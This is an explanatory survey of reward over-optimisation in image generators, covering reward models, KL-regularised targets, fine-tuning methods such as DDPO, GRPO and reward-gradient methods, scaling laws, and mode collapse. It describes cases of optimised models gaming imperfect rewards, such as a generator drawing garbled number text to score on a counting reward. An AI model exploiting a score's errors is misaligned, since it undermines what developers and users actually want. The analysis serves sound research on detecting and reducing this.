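# Reward over-optimisation in image generators, and steering at test time as an alternative to fine-tuning

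## Image generators, reward models and what over-optimisation means

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a written description called a prompt. Most current generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. They learn by imitating very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. Even a good imitation of the web is not quite what users want, because the generator may miscount objects, distort limbs, or produce dull images. Developers therefore often adjust a finished generator to produce images that people prefer. Asking people about every image would take too long, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human preference. It gives each image a score, usually taking the prompt into account, and developers adjust the generator to raise that score.

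The reward model's score only approximates the true objective, which is whatever the designers want, such as images that people judge better. Up to a point, raising the score also improves the images. Beyond it, the score keeps climbing while the images become oversaturated, distorted, repetitive or unfaithful to the prompt. This is reward over-optimisation, which much of the literature on image generators calls reward hacking.

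### From noise to image

The basic recipe for a diffusion model comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image x_0 and add a little Gaussian noise to it, T times over, until nothing of the image remains. The noisy image after t steps is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. A network ε_θ receives x_t and t (and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt) and learns to estimate ε. Its training minimises the squared error of that estimate.

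Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws pure noise x_T and then computes, for t = T down to 1,

x_{t−1} = (x_t − b_t/√(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − b_t) + σ_t z

where b_t is the variance of the noise that step t added on the way up, z is fresh noise and σ_t sets its strength. Each step subtracts part of the estimated noise, rescales, and mixes in a little new randomness, except at the last step, which adds none. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Current models need far fewer: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 by default.

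At any point in this loop the network also supplies a guess at the finished picture. Solve the first formula for x_0, put the network's estimate in place of ε, and the result is the denoised prediction:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √a_t

Because the training loss is a squared error, this guess approximates E[x_0 | x_t], the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Early in sampling, many images are still possible, so their mean is blurry. When Ho and colleagues displayed the prediction during sampling, large features appeared first and details last.

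Reward models learn from people's votes on clean images, so they have no basis for scoring noisy ones. Scoring an image before denoising ends therefore means scoring the denoised prediction, x̂_0. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried this over 40 denoising steps. Every image scored low up to step 15, the better ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and the scores separated good results from bad only from about step 30. The denoised prediction is also an average of the possible final images, and its score is not the same as the average of their scores. Methods that steer by the denoised prediction carry this error.

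Flow models reach the same place by a straighter path. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe them as dominant in image generation. They mix image and noise linearly, x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1, where x_1 is noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity v = x_1 − x_0, and the sampler follows that velocity from t = 1 back to t = 0. (The denoised prediction is then simply x_t − t·v.) After the first draw of noise nothing in this procedure is random, which is a nuisance for any method that has to explore alternatives partway through. Liu and colleagues therefore convert it into a stochastic sampler:

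dx_t = [v + (σ_t²/2t) · (x_t + (1 − t)·v)] dt + σ_t dw

The expression x_t + (1 − t)·v is the model's estimate of the noise x_1. So the new sampler removes some extra estimated noise at each moment and adds fresh noise (dw) to compensate. With a perfect network and tiny steps, x_t has the same distribution at every t as in the deterministic sampler. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) explains that randomness enters the deterministic sampler only at the start, while it also enters the stochastic sampler along the whole path. Methods that rely on random denoising steps can therefore work on both families.

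### How reward models learn what people like

Most reward models for images learn from choices between two images made for the same prompt. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, give in its usual form. For a prompt c and images x and y,

P(people prefer x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(c, x) − r(c, y))))

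Equal scores mean that people split evenly between the two images. A one-point lead for x means that 73% prefer it, and a three-point lead means that 95% do. Training adjusts r to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probability over the whole dataset. The same method handles rankings of more than two images by treating each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all, then the best of the rest, and so on.

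The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score has no natural zero. The loss is computed only on images that somebody compared, so the score for any other image is an extrapolation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking to this limitation, because a reward model is accurate only within its training distribution and optimisation can move the generator outside it.

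The votes come from different sources. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a public web app in which a user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the losing image with a new one. Their reward model, PickScore, starts from CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to vectors in a common space. The score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, multiplied by a learned constant. A tie counts as half a vote for each image. Xu and colleagues hired annotators, who ranked four to nine images per prompt; a full ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2* (HPS v2), also hired annotators, but first had ChatGPT rewrite the user prompts they took from DiffusionDB, a public collection. Around 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB named one artist, Greg Rutkowski.

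The resulting scores predict people's choices moderately well. PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on 500 test examples, using a metric that gives half credit around ties. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this metric. Human experts (friends and colleagues of the team) scored 68.0%, though they did not know what the user had been hoping for. ImageReward reached 65.1% on its own test set, and its annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time. Much of the remaining error is probably due to disagreement among people, which a better network would not remove.

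A reward model's systematic errors are more worrying than its average accuracy, because optimisation concentrates on whichever errors raise the score. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than plain CLIP did, and that these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a clearer example of this. It is older than the others and uses no comparisons. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted a linear function of CLIP's image vector to people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image. The predictor takes no prompt, so it doesn't penalise images that fail to match their prompts. Some of the larger networks Schuhmann tried predicted the ratings slightly better, but the team chose the linear function because its ranking of web images looked best in their "subjective view". The predictor did no better than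 chance on the Pick-a-Pic test.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited this predictor and found that the ratings it was trained on came mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. It favours a narrow range of art. Edouard Cortès's paintings get a median score of 7.09, while Picasso's get 5.51. None of 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6, and neither did any of the 6,191 images from the Metropolitan Museum's department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. A generator tuned hard to this score is likely to drift towards one tradition of picture-making, even if no single image looks broken. The first Stable Diffusion already leaned that way before any such tuning, because its makers trained it on images that the predictor had scored 5 or higher.

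In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) criticise older reward models for being trained mostly on images from Stable Diffusion and its variants, with no high-quality photographs to represent the top of the scale. Their dataset adds such photographs and images from newer generators, and their model outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single number, to allow for inconsistent annotators. However, they selected the photographs by taking the top 10% in each category according to an aesthetic predictor, so their model may retain some of the preferences of older models.

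| Reward model | Built on | Human judgements | Images judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor V2 (2022) | CLIP, image only | Ratings from 1 to 10 | About 176,000 ratings of AI images, 15,000 logos, 250,000 photographs |
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP, a vision-language network | 136,892 compared pairs, hired annotators | DiffusionDB (Stable Diffusion output) |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP | 583,747 training examples from 4,375 app users | Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
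| HPS v2 (2023) | CLIP | 798,090 choices, 645,090 of them for training, by a hired team of 57 | Nine generators (four in the training part) and ordinary photographs |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL, a larger vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons | 16 generators and high-quality photographs |

### A definition

Reward hacking is hard to define formally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes two difficulties. First, if the reward is the true objective with its sign flipped, optimising it makes the true objective fall, but nobody would call that hacking, because the reward was never a sensible proxy. Second, a definition needs a threshold to decide whether a mediocre result counts as hacking or as a modest success.

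Their answer to both is to refer everything to a base policy, that is, to how the system behaved before optimisation. For image generators this is the pretrained model. Write p_pre for its distribution over images, r for the reward model, r_true for the true objective, and E_p for an average over images drawn from a distribution p. Then:

- r is a proxy for r_true if the two correlate positively over images drawn from p_pre;
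- r is hackable if some p that maximises E_p[r] has E_p[r_true] < E_{p_pre}[r_true].

This means that the policy that does best on the proxy does worse than the original pretrained model on what people wanted. He et al. adopt the second condition directly for text-to-image models.

Under this definition, r can be very wrong on images that the pretrained model almost never produces, which is where real reward models fail. Earlier attempts did not allow for that. One counted a proxy as unhackable only if it equalled the true reward up to scaling. Another line of work assumed that the two differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate their definition with a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but the optimised cars block the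 on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while drivers on the ramps are stuck indefinitely. In a language-model test where a larger reward model served as the true reward, unrestrained optimisation of a smaller one lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16.

This definition differs from everyday usage in two ways. People who work on image generators tend to call a model over-optimised as soon as the true objective starts to fall, even if the model is still better than the one it started from. Most authors also count lost diversity as damage, but the definition averages over single images, so a generator that returns the same excellent picture every time does not count as over-optimised unless r_true includes variety.

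### The tilted distribution

The usual precaution is to charge for distance from the pretrained model. Instead of maximising the reward alone, choose p to maximise

E_p[r(x)] − α · KL(p ‖ p_pre)

The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ p_pre) = E_p[log(p(x)/p_pre(x))], is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as p puts weight on images that are rare under p_pre. The constant α sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a small α means hard optimisation of the reward.

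This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one average:

E_p[r] − α·KL(p ‖ p_pre) = −α · E_p[ log( p(x) / (p_pre(x)·exp(r(x)/α)) ) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all images and define

p_tar(x) = p_pre(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z

Substituting this in turns the objective into −α·KL(p ‖ p_tar) + α·log Z. The second term does not depend on p, and the first is never positive and reaches zero only when p = p_tar, so p_tar is the optimum. This tilted distribution is the pretrained distribution p_pre reweighted by exp(r/α). In *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) also interpret it as an application of Bayes' rule, with p_pre as the prior and exp(r/α) as the evidence that an image is good.

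What α does is easiest to see through a ratio that He and colleagues write down. For any two images,

p_tar(x)/p_tar(y) = p_pre(x)/p_pre(y) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/α)

The reward gap sits in an exponent, divided by α. The pretrained odds enter only as a fixed factor in front.

Suppose the pretrained model can produce only three images for a prompt, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 5, 6 and 9. The first two scores are right, but the third image is an artefact that people would give a 3. Real reward models also make this kind of mistake. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of one clean and one flawed image, and the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed one higher in 118 of them.

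| | First image | Second image | Artefact | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 5.33 | 5.27 |
| α = 4 | 63.7% | 33.9% | 2.5% | 5.44 | 5.29 |
| α = 1 | 34.4% | 38.8% | 26.8% | 6.46 | 4.85 |
| α = 0.25 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 99.98% | 9.00 | 3.00 |

Over images from the pretrained model, the reward and the true value have a correlation of about 0.41, so the reward is a legitimate proxy by the first condition. It is also hackable, since maximising it outright produces the artefact every time and gives a true value of 3. Between the pretrained model and outright maximisation, the reward keeps rising as α decreases, but the true value peaks near α = 4. At α = 2.5 the true value has fallen to 5.28, still above that of the pretrained model. By α = 2 it has dropped below that of the pretrained model (5.26).

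Moving all the probability onto an image that the pretrained model produces once in a hundred tries gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. At α = 4 the penalty is 18.4 points of reward, more than the 3.67 gained. At α = 0.25 it is 1.15 points, less than the gain, so the model collapses onto the artefact. The KL penalty also treats rare images alike, whether they are good or bad. If the third image had been a masterpiece instead of an artefact, α = 4 would still have kept it at 2.5%.

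With a real generator, nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible image. There are two ways to approximate it. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, by reinforcement learning or by passing the reward model's gradient back through the sampling steps, until the generator's own distribution is close to the target. The training happens once, and generating each image afterwards takes no more compute than before. Test-time alignment leaves the weights alone and changes the sampling, for instance by nudging x_t in the direction that raises the reward of the denoised prediction, or by denoising several candidates in parallel and copying the promising ones. This takes extra compute for every image, but a new reward needs no retraining. Kim and colleagues argue that fine-tuning tends to over-optimise the reward and simple nudging to under-optimise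 it, and that a well-designed method using a population of candidates can come closer to the target than either. How much this protects against over-optimisation depends on the target, since at α = 0.25 even a perfect sampler would return the artefact 99.98% of the time.

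## How fine-tuning exploits a reward model's errors

Fine-tuning changes a generator's weights θ to raise the average reward, E[r(c, x_0)], over prompts c and finished images x_0. Methods differ in how much information about the reward model they get from each image. Some get a single number, some get a full gradient, and one family doesn't use a reward model. This affects which errors a method can find and how quickly. Those errors do so much damage for a more general reason, which applies to any method that optimises an imperfect score.

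### Policy gradients over the denoising steps

The obvious approach is to make high-scoring images more probable. Unfortunately nobody can compute the probability of a finished image, because it sums over every path of noise that could have led there. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by working with single denoising steps. Each step is a Gaussian with a mean μ_θ(x_t, c, t) that the network computes and a fixed variance σ_t², so its probability is easy to write down. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), treats every step as a decision in a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the noisy image with its prompt and step number, the action is the next noisy image, and the reward arrives only at the end. The weights then move in the direction

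E[ r(c, x_0) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability is (x_{t−1} − μ_θ)/σ_t² times the gradient of μ_θ, where x_{t−1} − μ_θ is the random noise that the sampler added. The update therefore shifts the predicted mean towards the noise from runs with high rewards and away from the noise from runs with low rewards. Rewards count as high or low relative to the prompt, because Black and colleagues subtract a running mean of that prompt's rewards and divide by their running standard deviation.

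This estimate holds only for images from the current weights, so a batch of images would normally allow one update. A second version of DDPO gets more out of each batch by multiplying every term by the ratio

p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where p_old is the generator that produced the batch. It clips the ratio to within 0.0001 of 1, a very tight limit by the standards of reinforcement learning. The team collected 256 images per round and made four updates from them. Clipping keeps the generator close to its own recent past, but nothing in DDPO ties it to the pretrained model.

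DDPO uses only one number per finished image, with no indication of what in the image earned it, so it can reinforce only what the generator already produces occasionally. Black and colleagues encountered this limit with the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike". The pretrained model never succeeded at it, and training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, since no attempt would have scored clearly above the rest. The model improved on it because training on other prompts carried over. Likewise, the generator has to produce an image that triggers a reward model's error before an update can make such images more common. This limit weakens as training continues, because each round samples from the generator as updated by the previous round. An oddity that once appeared in one image in a thousand can become common, and the generator can then start to produce more extreme versions of it.

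Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, arrived at the same policy gradient at about the same time and added a charge for leaving the pretrained model. The KL divergence between finished images is out of reach for the same reason as before, so they replace it with an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. With their two weights folded into a single α, the training loss goes down along the gradient

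E[ −r(c, x_0) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) + α · Σ_t ∇_θ KL(p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_pre(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)) ]

This drops one term of the exact gradient to save computation. Each KL term compares two Gaussians with the same variance, so it equals ‖μ_θ − μ_pre‖²/(2σ_t²), the scaled squared distance between the two predicted means. Like any KL penalty, it contains no information about where the reward model is wrong.

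### Comparing images within a group

Since 2025 much of the work on flow models has used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which began as a method for training language models. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) names Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO as the methods that brought it to these models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of G images, and each image's reward becomes an advantage:

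A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training then maximises the average, over images and denoising steps, of

min( ρ·A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i )

where ρ is the same ratio of new to old step probabilities as in DDPO, and ε sets how far it may move. Flow-GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty. Since ρ makes sense only if the steps are random, these methods need the stochastic version of the flow sampler.

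The training signal is still one number per image, and after normalisation it reflects only how the image's reward compares with the others in its group. Four images with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore get the same advantages as four with rewards of 0.220, 0.221, 0.222 and 0.223. The images in the second group may be equally good and differ only by the reward model's noise, yet the update is as large as for the first. As training makes the images for a prompt more alike, groups like the second should become more common. DDPO's running statistics have the same tendency, but they respond more slowly because they average over a longer history.

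### Passing the gradient back through the sampler

Most reward models are neural networks, so they can supply far more than a score. Once the sampler's random draws are fixed, the finished image x_0 is a differentiable function of θ, and the chain rule gives

∇_θ r(c, x_0) = (∂r/∂x_0) · (∂x_0/∂θ)

The first factor is how much the score changes with each value in the image. Computing the second requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable, so Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients.

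The methods that do follow the reward model's gradient shorten its path back through the sampler. In reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues published with ImageReward, the sampler runs to a randomly chosen step among the last ten of 40, predicts the denoised image directly from there, and passes the gradient back through that prediction only. Xu and colleagues had found that scores of the predicted image separate good results from bad at these late steps. DRaFT (2023) differentiates through the whole chain or, to save computation, through only the last K steps, where K can be as small as 1. AlignProp (2023) randomly picks the number of steps to differentiate through for each update. Because late steps mostly settle details, a gradient that reaches only those steps should mainly change texture and fine structure, so the reward model's texture-dependent errors would be the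 easiest to exploit.

The reward gradient for a 512 × 512 colour image contains 786,432 numbers, whereas DDPO gets one number per image. The gradient points towards a higher score even when no image in the batch shows the relevant feature, so the generator doesn't have to find an error by chance. If a faint pattern raises the score without improving the image, the gradient contains that pattern from the first update. Using the gradient requires a differentiable reward, which rules out file size after JPEG compression, for example.

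### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO (2023) removes the reward model from the loop. Its derivation starts from the tilted distribution, p_tar = p_pre · exp(r/α)/Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(c, x) = α · log( p_tar(x | c) / p_pre(x | c) ) + α · log Z(c)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown Z cancels. With the generator p_θ in place of p_tar, the probability that people prefer x to y becomes

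1 / (1 + exp( −α · [ log(p_θ(x)/p_pre(x)) − log(p_θ(y)/p_pre(y)) ] ))

Training maximises the probability of people's recorded choices under this formula. The image probabilities are again unavailable, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. It adds the same amount of noise to both images of a pair and replaces log(p_θ(x)/p_pre(x)) with a constant times the drop in squared error on x from the pretrained network to the new one. The update therefore makes the network better at denoising the preferred image and worse at denoising the rejected one.

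Direct training on preferences learns only from votes on a fixed set of image pairs. There is no reward model whose errors the generator could learn to exploit, but the generator's new images are never scored either, so nothing corrects it when they go wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the two images in a pair, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one loses more probability. The votes do not determine which other images become more probable instead. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a reward model, and it has at least in language models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier work in which direct training on preferences produced the same rise and fall in true quality.

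### Do reward gradients make exploitation easier?

Methods that use the reward model's gradient ought to be the most prone to over-optimisation, because the gradient points directly towards whatever raises the score. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) takes this view and attributes over-optimisation partly to a "brittle gradient signal" from the reward model.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO, AlignProp and a third method, TDPO, for 200 epochs each with batches of 256 images. Most AlignProp runs ended in severe collapse and unrecognisable images, even with a KL penalty, so the team had to use earlier checkpoints for their comparisons. This is some evidence that AlignProp is more prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods. However, AlignProp learns more from each image, so after the same number of images it had probably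 optimised the reward much harder. A fair test would compare image quality at equal reward, which this experiment did not do.

DDPO also shows that a generator can exploit a reward model without using its gradient. Black and colleagues rewarded agreement between the prompt and a description of the image by LLaVA, a vision-language model. On prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add text resembling the number to the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and it still scored well. When larger compressed files earned a higher reward, the images ended as noise. This is weaker evidence that fine-tuning exploits errors, because noise is hard to compress, so the score was correct but didn't measure what people wanted. For each method, the team chose by eye the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated, much as Kim and colleagues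 later had to do with AlignProp.

In a milder case from the same paper, Black and colleagues trained with ImageReward as the reward, on four prompts and without a KL penalty, and used the LAION aesthetic predictor as a held-out reward. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. They called this over-optimisation significant but not severe.

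Using the reward model's gradients also does not always lead to over-optimisation. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* itself credits two gradient-based methods with reducing the problem, because they aim for the tilted distribution instead of the highest reward. The claim therefore seems right about speed, since gradients probably let a method reach errors sooner and with fewer images, including errors that random sampling would rarely find. It is less clear whether they also give worse images for the same reward, and a long enough policy-gradient run can find serious errors without using the reward model's gradients.

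### Selecting for overestimation

Optimisation does not have to search for errors to end up with them. Suppose a reward model's score is the true value plus an independent error. Among many images, the one with the highest score is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of this effect. If the true value X and the error Z are both normally distributed, then among images with score s the average true value is

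E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the error varies as much as the true value, half of any gain in the score comes from error and half from the true value, so the true value should keep rising as long as the score does. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of selection cannot by itself explain why the true value eventually falls. Either the errors are less regular than this account assumes, or something else causes the fall.

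The shape of the error distribution matters a great deal. Suppose the true quality of a generator's images has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One reward model adds normally distributed errors to the true quality. Another scores 99% of images exactly and overrates a random 1% by six points. Both models' errors have mean 0.06 and variance 0.36, so both scores have a correlation of 0.86 with true quality.

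| Score | Average true quality, normal errors | Average true quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 2.90 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 3.64 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 4.38 | 0.00 |

The second reward model is better up to a score of 3. Most images it scores at 4 are overrated, and images with that score are on average worse than an image picked at random. A test on ordinary images would hardly reveal the difference between the two models, because it measures average accuracy and the damage comes from one image in a hundred.

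Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human votes would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of them to train smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-N generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score; the alternative was standard reinforcement learning. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in true reward followed

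- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

with constants a and b that depend on the method and the proxy. The team chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Under the best-of-N law, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning law, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Because KL is d², the gain reaches zero at 4 times the KL at the peak for best-of-N and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, one value of the coefficient a fitted proxies of every size, so a better proxy differed only in having a smaller b, which made the peak higher and moved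 it to a larger distance. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.9 even at N = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning peaks at a somewhat higher true reward. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different amounts of exploitation, because a model can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, or do a lot of harm with a small, well-aimed change.

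Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can then gain more than

s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that the best of N Gaussian draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and picking it costs a KL divergence of roughly log N, hence √(2K). The data set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them suitable for the prompt, and in this model they reveal nothing about any other answer. Once K passes log(pM), a bigger budget cannot buy more true reward and only gives the proxy's errors more room.

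To test the law, they treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true gain that best-of-N achieved, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't establish the exact form. The results for the two larger proxies favour √(log M), at least when the labels are free of noise.

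Either way, more data helps only a little. If image reward models obeyed the same law, collecting ten times the 583,747 training examples behind PickScore would raise √(log M) by about 8%. That is a large assumption, because the theory treats answers as unrelated, with p as a crude allowance for overlap between prompts, whereas a real reward model learns about one image from votes on similar ones. The experiments also covered only text, and used neither human votes nor a trained policy. Still, the result suggests that collecting more votes of the same kind won't solve over-optimisation by itself.

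### Scores off the training data

The rare large errors in the table fell on images at random. In practice they probably cluster among the kinds of images that the reward model has seen few examples of, and fine-tuning moves the generator towards such images. Fan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the generator learns from a fixed set of its own earlier images, with more weight on those that scored well. Supervised fine-tuning only imitates images that the pretrained model could already produce. Reinforcement learning can move the generator to any distribution with a high reward, even one almost entirely outside the pretrained model's usual range. Fan and colleagues count it as an advantage that the reward model scores these new images during training. This helps if the scores are accurate, but the reward model has had the least training on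 these images. Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce image quality. Fan and colleagues note that it often gave oversaturated images, and they suspect the fixed dataset was the cause.

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, split the damage into three parts. In their setting a developer has many unlabelled images and a smaller set of n images with noisy reward labels. They fit a reward model to the labelled images, use it to label the rest, and train a diffusion model that takes a desired reward v as input. Realistic images lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. The true reward is linear inside the subspace, and a separate term depends on how far an image strays from it. The shortfall, v minus the average true reward of the images generated, is then at most the sum of three errors:

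- Reward estimation: √Tr(Σ_lab⁻¹ Σ_v) · O(√(k · log n / n)). Here Σ_lab is the (slightly regularised) covariance of the labelled images, and Σ_v is that of images with predicted reward v. More labels shrink this error. It grows when a high target calls for images that vary in directions the labelled set barely covers.
- On-support error: the difference in true reward, counting only the part inside the subspace, between the images that the diffusion model ought to produce for v and those it does produce.
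- Off-support error: the average loss of reward because images leave the subspace of realistic images.

A better reward model reduces only the first error. The other two come from the generator and grow with v. In a special case that Yuan and colleagues work out, the bound on the on-support error grows in proportion to v while v is below k, and with the square of v above that. The journal version of this work, *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), explicitly defines the off-support term as a penalty and extends the analysis to votes between two images.

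In a simulation with k = 16 and 64 dimensions in total, the average true reward followed the target closely at first, then fell as the target rose further and the samples left the subspace. Yuan and colleagues also ran a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The true reward was an image classifier with a random final layer, which turned out to favour colourful natural scenes. They trained a second network to predict this reward, using images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and steered the sampling with that network's gradient. As they raised the target from 1 to 16, the predicted reward kept rising, but the gap between it and the true reward widened. The images grew more vivid and then degraded.

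This setup exaggerates the effect, because a reward model trained on photographs 32 pixels wide is poorly suited to judging Stable Diffusion's output. The bound also covers only generators that aim for a stated reward. Reinforcement learning instead keeps pushing the reward higher until someone stops the training, which if anything makes the two terms that grow with v more worrying. The analysis gives no comparable bound for DDPO or GRPO.

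### Lost modes and the reverse KL divergence

Fine-tuned generators also tend to lose variety, and a common explanation is that the objective causes this. Maximising the reward minus the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(p_θ ‖ p_tar), the reverse KL divergence from the tilted distribution. This divergence is the average of log(p_θ(x)/p_tar(x)) over the generator's own images. The average becomes large if the generator produces images that the target almost rules out, but images that the generator never produces do not enter it, even if the target contains them. Minimising reverse KL is therefore said to be mode-seeking, meaning that the generator covers some of the target's peaks, or modes, and leaves out the rest.

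Kim and colleagues show this with a small diffusion model trained on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussian clusters. One of the simple rewards they applied, −x²/100 − y², favours points near the horizontal axis and is almost flat along it, so the tilted distribution keeps several separate clusters. Reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation both aimed at this target, but each covered only some of the clusters. Kim and colleagues' own method, which leaves the weights unchanged and samples with a population of candidates, covered them all and came closest to the target by earth mover's distance, a measure of how far one set of points has to move to match another.

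The objective gives little incentive to recover a lost mode. If a generator matches the target except for missing a mode of weight w, its reverse KL divergence is −log(1 − w). Missing half of the target gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, which the training objective multiplies by α. Kim and colleagues' sampler uses α = 0.01 for the aesthetic score. In a fine-tuning run with that α, losing half of the target would be penalised as much as a drop of 0.007 in a score that runs from 1 to 10. The noise in a batch of 256 images could easily hide that difference. A mode that has become rare by chance may also not recover, because a mode with no images in a batch has no direct influence on that update.

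Yet the reverse KL divergence is zero only when p_θ equals p_tar, so an exact minimiser would keep every mode at its proper weight. The collapse must therefore come from the optimisation, or from a network too limited to represent the target. A further experiment by Kim and colleagues points to the optimisation. They kept the objective but varied whether training began from the pretrained model or from random weights, and whether the network received the gradient of the target's log-density. Only the network that started from random weights and received the gradient recovered all the modes. Kim and colleagues suggest that a pretrained start makes collapse more likely because the model can at first sample only from the pretrained distribution. They used networks with two layers of 64 units on a toy problem, so the explanation may not fully apply to large generators.

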